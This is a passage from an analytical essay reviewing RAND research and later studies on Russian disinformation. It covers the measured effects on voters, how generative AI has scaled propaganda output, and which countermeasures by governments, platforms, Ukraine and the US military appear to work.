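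They found no meaningful relationship with voting either. They estimated that exposure reduced the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a reduction of 1.15 points to an increase of 0.78. They compare this with Trump's winning margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they mistakenly call his narrowest win. He won Michigan by only about 0.2 points. Wisconsin is still a sensible comparison, because Clinton would have lost even if she had won Michigan and Pennsylvania without it.

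The top of the interval is therefore about the size of the Wisconsin margin, so the voting result is less decisive than "no effect" suggests. However, only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even an effect at the top of the interval would have moved the electorate as a whole much less.

The study is observational, so something else could have influenced both what people saw and how their views changed. For example, people who were already warming to Trump might have started following accounts that retweeted Russian posts. That would make the campaign look more effective than it was, so it probably doesn't explain why the study found no effect. A more serious problem is that the researchers know which posts were in people's timelines but not which ones they read. This kind of measurement error tends to hide real effects, especially small ones.

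The study also covers only Twitter and one kind of operation. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users might have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years, but Eady and colleagues have no data on how it affected them. Their results also don't cover the emails that GRU hackers stole and leaked, which could have influenced voters through ordinary news coverage even if they never saw a Russian tweet. And because a small number of mostly Republican users received nearly all the Russian posts, a campaign that reached undecided voters might have produced a different result.

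Even with these limits, the study supports the RAND position and makes it more precise. In 2019 it was fair to call the effect on American voters unknown. It now seems likely that the IRA's 2016 tweets had a very small effect on them.

### What AI has changed so far

The evidence that generative AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce is much stronger than the evidence that it has made propaganda more persuasive.

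Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a real campaign run through DCWeekly.org, a website that BBC journalists and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub had exposed in December 2023 as part of a Russian-backed network. The researchers examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the site's operators began using AI, and found that output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports that the articles were no less credible or persuasive than before.

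The study shows that the operators could produce far more articles without an obvious loss of quality, which removes one reason for them to hold back. This result is important but easy to overstate. The study compared the site's newer articles with its older ones, and if the older ones persuaded hardly anyone, equally persuasive new ones won't do much better. Doubling the number of articles also doesn't necessarily double the readership.

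Other operations have also increased their output. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes research by the nonprofit Reset Tech and the Finnish software company Check First on a campaign called Operation Overload. The campaign produced 587 different pieces of content in eight months, most of them with the help of AI. The operators used free consumer tools to turn a single story into several pieces. This count also doesn't show whether anyone believed the content.

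Cheaper production may also bring in new operators. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer these services, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

The material is often of poor quality. NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) reports that the analytics company Graphika studied nine influence operations, including some it linked to Russia and China, and found that all of them had increasingly adopted generative AI but often used it badly. This is consistent with the findings on DCWeekly, a more competent site, but it is a reason not to treat DCWeekly as typical.

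More output matters most if it reaches new people. If exposure is still as concentrated as it was on Twitter in 2016, much of the extra material will go to people who already see plenty of it and mostly agree with it. None of these findings about AI establishes whether the extra material is reaching new people or the same ones.

### Is notoriety a success in itself?

Treyger and colleagues argue that the attention Russia's campaigns have received is "a kind of success". If people think foreign disinformation is everywhere, they may stop trusting the news and start doubting that elections are legitimate. A campaign could then do harm without persuading anyone of its messages.

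Eady and colleagues similarly suggest that the IRA may have had its largest effect "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful". In their view, continuing arguments about whether Russia decided the 2016 election have encouraged distrust of the electoral system, which may have made Americans more willing to believe claims of voter fraud in 2020.

The mechanism makes sense, but neither team tested it. Eady and colleagues cite two newspaper articles and a law journal article, not measurements of trust, to support the link between speculation about Russia and doubts about the election's legitimacy. A proper test would show some people news of foreign interference and others unrelated news, then compare their confidence in the election result. It would also need to separate accurate reports that interference took place from claims that it changed the outcome, because the two could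 have very different effects. Without such evidence, it is hard to say how much of the distrust comes from Russia and how much from American politicians who dispute election results for their own reasons.

Claims of Russian success also risk becoming impossible to disprove if a campaign counts as successful both when it persuades people and when journalists expose it. Only a campaign that nobody noticed would then count as a failure. Notoriety should count as a success only where there is some sign that it reduced trust, or at least gave the Kremlin something it wanted.

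If the argument is right, though, people who exaggerate Russia's power when they warn about disinformation would help to cause the damage they describe. That is a good reason for officials and journalists to report how many people disinformation reaches separately from how it affects them.

### Does Russia think it works?

Treyger and colleagues conclude that Russia considers its campaigns worthwhile. In 2018 Daniel Coats, then the U.S. director of national intelligence, said there should be "no doubt" that Russia saw its past efforts as successful.

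Some of the evidence consists of public boasts. Konstantin Rykov, a businessman and propagandist who had served in the Russian parliament, said, "We succeeded, Trump is president," but added that the same thing had not worked for Marine Le Pen in France. Colonel-General Aleksandr Dvornikov said Russia would not have succeeded in Aleppo and other parts of Syria without information operations. Andrey Krutskikh, an adviser to Putin, compared Russia's information capabilities to acquiring a nuclear weapon and said the country was "at the verge" of having something that would let it talk to the Americans as equals.

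These statements are about different things. Dvornikov was talking about information operations in a war, and Krutskikh was describing a capability Russia was about to have. Only Rykov claimed to have changed the result of a Western election, and he had an obvious interest in taking credit for it.

Officials have similar incentives in private. In early 2014 a GRU campaign in Ukraine received 200,000 Facebook views in a day, partly because the officers had apparently bought advertisements. They then told their superiors that the "overwhelming majority" of social media users agreed with the posts. Views don't measure agreement, but the claim would have made the campaign look successful. If many reports are like this one, Russia's leaders may think these campaigns work much better than the evidence supports.

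Treyger and colleagues accept that boasts are partly self-serving and that funding probably depends on apparent success, but they argue that Russia's behaviour supports the same conclusion. Russian operators continued after platforms blocked their accounts and investigators exposed them. The attempt to damage Emmanuel Macron in the 2017 French election largely failed, yet Russian actors later spread disinformation about France's yellow vest protests.

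Russia's continued use of disinformation campaigns is better evidence that they work than its agencies' claims of success, but it isn't conclusive. An agency that exaggerates its results to protect its budget also has a reason to keep running campaigns. And when a campaign costs a few hundred dollars, it can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Russian leaders could therefore continue for years without being confident that any of the campaigns work.

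This uncertainty matters less for the RAND team's main practical conclusion, that the campaigns are likely to continue, because low costs, career incentives and real confidence are all reasons to keep running them. It matters more to anyone trying to stop them. Proof of failure might discourage leaders who sincerely believe in the campaigns, but it would do little to discourage officials whose jobs depend on running them.

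## Which countermeasures work, and what do the authors recommend?

Treyger and colleagues sort countermeasures by whether they target the production, distribution or consumption of disinformation. Governments can try to stop Russian operators from producing it. Platforms can limit its distribution by closing accounts or ranking false stories lower. Fact-checkers and teachers can make readers harder to fool. All of these measures depend on detecting the campaign and on institutions with the authority to respond. The scheme builds on earlier RAND work in which Bodine-Baron and colleagues traced a "disinformation chain" from Russia's leaders, through their proxies and the platforms, to American readers.

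Deterrence applies mostly to the production stage and takes two forms. Deterrence by punishment threatens penalties, such as sanctions or criminal charges, that outweigh the gains, while deterrence by denial persuades operators that they will fail. U.S. Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, tried both in 2018, sending warnings to individual Russian operatives and taking the IRA offline on the day of the midterm elections. Thomas Rid, a specialist on cyber conflict quoted by Cohen and colleagues, called this kind of operation a "pinprick", more annoying than deterring in the long run.

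On the whole, Treyger and colleagues find that Western countermeasures raised awareness of Russian activity, but they find little evidence that the measures deterred it. Awareness has some practical value. When someone planted a false report that German soldiers in Lithuania had raped a girl, Lithuanian officials recognised the pattern and quickly warned other NATO members, and the story failed to spread. After the 2019 European Parliament elections, EU officials announced that their work had helped deter attacks, but they reportedly admitted in private that they had no evidence of this. The EU's new Rapid Alert System had never issued an alert, because officials couldn't agree on whether any incident was serious enough.

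### Why did Russia leave Germany's 2017 election alone?

Germany is the most likely example of countermeasures that worked. Hackers linked to Russia had taken 16 gigabytes of data from its parliament in 2015, and someone had registered two websites with names that suggested a coming leak. German officials expected Russia to interfere and prepared for it. The domestic intelligence service briefed the parties on threats and opened a Twitter account to correct false stories. The parties agreed not to use bots or exploit leaked material. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier warned publicly that interference would damage relations for both sides.

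After that, the stolen data did not appear, there was no large targeted campaign, and nobody detected anything beyond the usual background activity. Erik Brattberg and Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggested that the preparations and warnings may have worked.

Tyson Barker, a foreign policy specialist, pointed out before the vote that Russia had little to gain because Germany was unlikely to change its position on the EU, NATO or Ukraine whoever won. Russia might still have wanted to stir up divisions, but other experts thought this would be difficult because Germans trusted their institutions and traditional media and were wary of news on Facebook and Twitter.

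Treyger and colleagues lean towards scepticism about deterrence, which seems right, but a single quiet election can't show whether deterrence works. The explanations are also compatible, because warnings probably work best when Russia has little to gain from interfering anyway. A better test would compare several elections with similar stakes, some with strong official warnings and some without. By 2019 some experts believed that Russia was again meddling in German politics. They pointed to websites that stirred up conflict between the far-right AfD party and its opponents. The sites ran on a server that Russian hackers had also used, though the attribution was uncertain.

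### Did indictments fail to stop the IRA?

The dates weaken the report's American evidence against deterrence. Treyger and colleagues note that the United States imposed sanctions and indicted people who ran the IRA, and that platforms removed its accounts in large numbers. They then cite figures showing that from 2015 to 2017 the IRA's average monthly posts increased more than tenfold on Facebook and more than doubled on Instagram. But the main indictment is dated 16 February 2018, so these figures can't show how the IRA reacted to it.

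The figures come from *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, in which Howard, Ganesh and colleagues studied data that the platforms had given to a Senate committee. They show that the IRA kept posting after U.S. intelligence agencies publicly described Russia's interference in January 2017, so exposure alone did not stop it. But the figures cover only known IRA accounts and can't show how much the IRA would have posted if nobody had exposed it.

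Project Lakhta's budget is better evidence for the same conclusion. It ran well above its 2017 rate in the first half of 2018, and most of that period came after the indictment, so the charges evidently didn't cause funding to collapse quickly. They may still have made recruitment harder or discouraged individual employees, which wouldn't show up in a budget total.

Treyger and colleagues give three reasons why punishment might fail. Russia was already under sanctions for so many other things that stopping disinformation might not have brought it much relief. Operators who can plausibly deny their work have good reason to hide it better instead of giving it up. And Russian officials may treat a threat as a provocation. In 2018, Bodine-Baron and colleagues advised the United States to prioritize defensive measures over punishments.

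### What Ukraine tried

Ukraine went further than any Western country in countering Russian disinformation because it saw Russia as a threat to its existence. Its most basic reform was the "One Voice" policy, which aimed to stop the government from contradicting itself. The heads of government agencies met daily, agreed on a common account of events and presented it at the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, a private organisation founded in 2014. The policy's supporters say it helped to raise public trust in the army despite defeats. Treyger and colleagues think it at least gave Russia fewer official mistakes to exploit, but they could not separate its effect on public opinion from other influences.

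Much of the response came from outside the government. Volunteers and journalists founded StopFake, which exposes false stories, and InformNapalm, which investigates Russian operations. By 2019 StopFake was publishing in 11 languages, which shows demand for its work but not how many readers changed their minds. The army knew it lacked media skills, so it brought in civilian advisers, and the General Staff assembled a team that included sociologists, psychologists and camera operators.

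Officers told the RAND team that they couldn't enforce the army's ban on mobile phones at the front because soldiers smuggled them in. A technical method of hiding which phone masts the soldiers were using worked for a while and then became obsolete.

In May 2017 Ukraine blocked the Russian social network VKontakte (VK). Dek, Kononova and Marchenko analysed more than 300,000 Ukrainian profiles in *The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine* (2019) and found that VK's audience fell significantly. *Two important results of Ukraine's ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (Euromaidan Press, 2019) reports that the number of active users fell threefold and that those who remained became more closely connected, more radical and more anti-Ukrainian. Treyger and colleagues conclude that the ban may have driven away apolitical users and left a smaller but more virulent network. Russia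 shifted its efforts to Facebook, YouTube and Ukrainian television.

Later research complicates this account. Golovchenko (2022), in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, used the ban on VK as a natural experiment and found that it reduced activity on the site even though the vast majority of users could legally and technically get round it. Users with strong political and social ties to Russia were at least as likely to be affected as those with weak ties. Golovchenko argues that people used VK less because it had become less convenient to open, whatever they thought of the state.

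If pro-Russian users cut back as much as everyone else, a greater tendency to stay can't explain why VK became more radical. The people who stayed may have posted more about politics, or ties to Russia may be a poor guide to who writes propaganda. Either way, the ban seems to have reduced activity among users with ties to Russia, not only among apolitical users. None of these studies measured whether Ukrainians' opinions changed. A democracy at peace would also find such a ban much harder to justify.

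A later RAND report by Todd Helmus and Khrystyna Holynska, *Ukrainian Resistance to Russian Disinformation* (2024), draws lessons from the full-scale war. Like the earlier study, it describes civil society as a large part of the Ukrainian response. The effect of countermeasures is still hard to measure, because Ukrainians in 2022 could see the invasion for themselves, which probably discredited Russian messages more than any fact-checker could.

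### Debunking and media literacy

Treyger and colleagues are doubtful about debunking because people don't easily change their minds, and those whom Russia targets may be the least likely to read a correction. They also warn that a correction might backfire by repeating the false claim and so making it more familiar. On this view, a fact-checker should write "Obama is Christian" rather than restate the rumour that he is Muslim.

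Newer experiments give little support to the fear of backfire that was common among researchers in the 2010s. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that strengthened the false belief. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested the familiarity problem in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) by showing people corrections of false claims that were new to them. A week later, these participants generally relied on the claims no more than people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections. Ecker and Lewandowsky also co-wrote the 2017 study that the RAND report cites for its warning.

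The more serious problem is reaching enough people. The weekly review from the EU's team for countering Russian disinformation had about 20,000 readers, mostly experts and journalists. Its audience was concentrated in countries where people already knew about the threat. Journalists can pass a correction on to a wider public, but someone who gets most of their news from partisan accounts may never see it.

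Treyger and colleagues found no consensus among researchers that media literacy training, which teaches the public to judge sources, builds resistance to propaganda. Many people recommend the training, and Finland is the usual example of its success. But Finland also has a highly educated population, professional media and long experience of Russian pressure, so its resilience may owe little to the training.

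### The advice to the armed forces

The nine recommendations in the Russia volume are for the Air Force and the joint force. They deal mostly with awareness and consumption, because platforms control most distribution and the wider government decides on sanctions.

Two of the recommendations concern detection. The military should monitor campaigns against its members and operations on smaller and foreign platforms as well as on Facebook and Twitter, and avoid blaming Russia for everything that resembles Russian propaganda. After U.S.-led strikes on Syria in April 2018, the Pentagon claimed that Russian trolls had increased by 2,000 percent in 24 hours. The Digital Forensics Lab found no evidence that Russia was behind more than a small amount of the trolling. The percentage also means little without a starting number, since an increase from 10 accounts to 210 would be 2,000 percent. Because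 many Westerners hold pro-Russian views independently, Treyger and colleagues want human analysts to check what algorithms flag.

Another group of recommendations is about protecting people and their data:

- **Troops and families** should learn to recognise disinformation, including messages from hacked accounts of people they know. Military exercises should include realistic examples.
- **Phones and social media** need narrow rules, such as limits on what troops may post, instead of general bans that they would evade.
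- **Senior officials** should put as little of substance as possible into emails and phone calls, so that hackers have less to leak.

The advice on phones draws partly on a NATO exercise in which researchers played the enemy. They collected a great deal of information about soldiers through social media and tracked their movements, and two of their five fake profiles went undetected. Treyger and colleagues suggest repeating such experiments, since soldiers may remember being fooled in training better than a lecture. The exercise measured only how exposed the soldiers were, so it did not test whether the experience changed their habits, though the idea is plausible.

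The RAND team recommends that the military explain its own activities early and consistently, and build the capacity to correct false stories about them. The military would have to weigh the need for secrecy against the chance that Russia will spread its own version of events if the military says nothing. For other subjects, the team would prefer the military to work through nongovernmental groups, because they know the local setting and have more credibility, and because many Americans think the government should not rule on what is true.

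The remaining recommendation is that Air Force Special Operations Command consider how Russia will see its deployments. Russian analysts pay close attention to broadcasting aircraft such as Commando Solo and tend to exaggerate their capabilities. Sending one to a former Soviet republic while NATO troops were moving nearby could look like preparation for an attack. The authors don't rule out such deployments, but they want commanders to take this risk into account.

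These are sensible precautions, and most would be useful against other adversaries too. But Treyger and colleagues present them as best practices without estimating their costs or ranking them, and there is little evidence that training or message discipline reduces the effect of disinformation. The Air Force also had little capacity to carry them out. Its new course for information operations officers produced its first nine graduates in December 2020, according to Roza (2021) in *Air Force special operations’ next big battlefield*.

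### Should the United States go on the offensive?

Some experts wanted a more aggressive response. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that Russia would keep targeting the United States until the US government began its own offensive information campaign. The appendix to the Russia volume identifies weaknesses that such a campaign could exploit, including corruption, falling living standards and tensions between Russia's ethnic and religious groups. A video by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny about the prime minister's alleged corruption had reached 20 million views.

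Treyger and colleagues nevertheless advise caution. Western governments condemn covert manipulation of other countries' politics, so using it themselves would damage their reputation. The Kremlin could limit a campaign's audience, and many Russians would dismiss the material as Western propaganda. If the campaign worked, it could endanger Russian dissidents or lead Moscow to start a conflict abroad as a distraction.

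They also fear escalation. Putin seems to have believed that the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of financial records that embarrassed his associates. The Russian journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan think this contributed to the decision to leak the Democratic Party's emails. But if the Kremlin blames the United States even for leaks the Americans didn't organise, American restraint may not reassure it much. Concerns about reputation and doubtful benefits are stronger reasons for caution.

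Treyger and colleagues are more open to messages aimed at individual operatives. A programmer who wants to work or take holidays in Europe has reason to fear an indictment, and an IRA employee may be working there only for the pay. Such messages probably wouldn't change the Kremlin's policy, but they might make it harder to find staff. The authors acknowledge there is little evidence on how well this works.

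### The wider government and the platforms

The series overview advises the rest of the U.S. government. Cohen and colleagues found that responsibility was split among many agencies and that nobody had the power to coordinate them. They recommend a public strategy that sets out who does what. The government should work with technology companies without leaving the job to them, since a company's commercial interests may differ from the country's. It should support civil society groups without compromising their independence, avoid banning social networks and protect free speech. Any offensive campaign should concentrate on truthful information.

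The Russia volume also recommends that the United States strengthen the State Department's Global Engagement Center, the government's lead office against foreign disinformation, and continue the awareness work of the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Both have since closed. Congress let the centre's legal authority expire in December 2024, after Republicans accused it of supporting groups that tried to suppress conservative media. Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut its smaller successor in April 2025, saying it had spent millions of dollars to silence and censor Americans. James Rubin, a former head of the centre, called the closure a form of unilateral disarmament.

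Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force in February 2025. She wrote in a memo that this would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of "further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion". Critics replied that the decision would leave American elections more exposed to foreign interference.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also changed course. In January 2025 it announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Angie Drobnic Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, replied that fact-checkers had only added context to posts and had never removed them.

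Meta's decision particularly weakens RAND's advice that the military rely on independent groups for much of the debunking. A member of one fact-checking organisation had told Cohen and colleagues that Facebook's money came without restrictions and paid for work the group was already doing.

The effect of closing the government offices is harder to judge. In 2018 the Global Engagement Center had 25 initiatives against Russian propaganda in 21 countries, but Cohen and colleagues point out that such figures measure effort, not results. Officials across the government told the researchers that they struggled to measure whether their work was effective. There is therefore little evidence either that the centre worked or that the country lost nothing when it closed.
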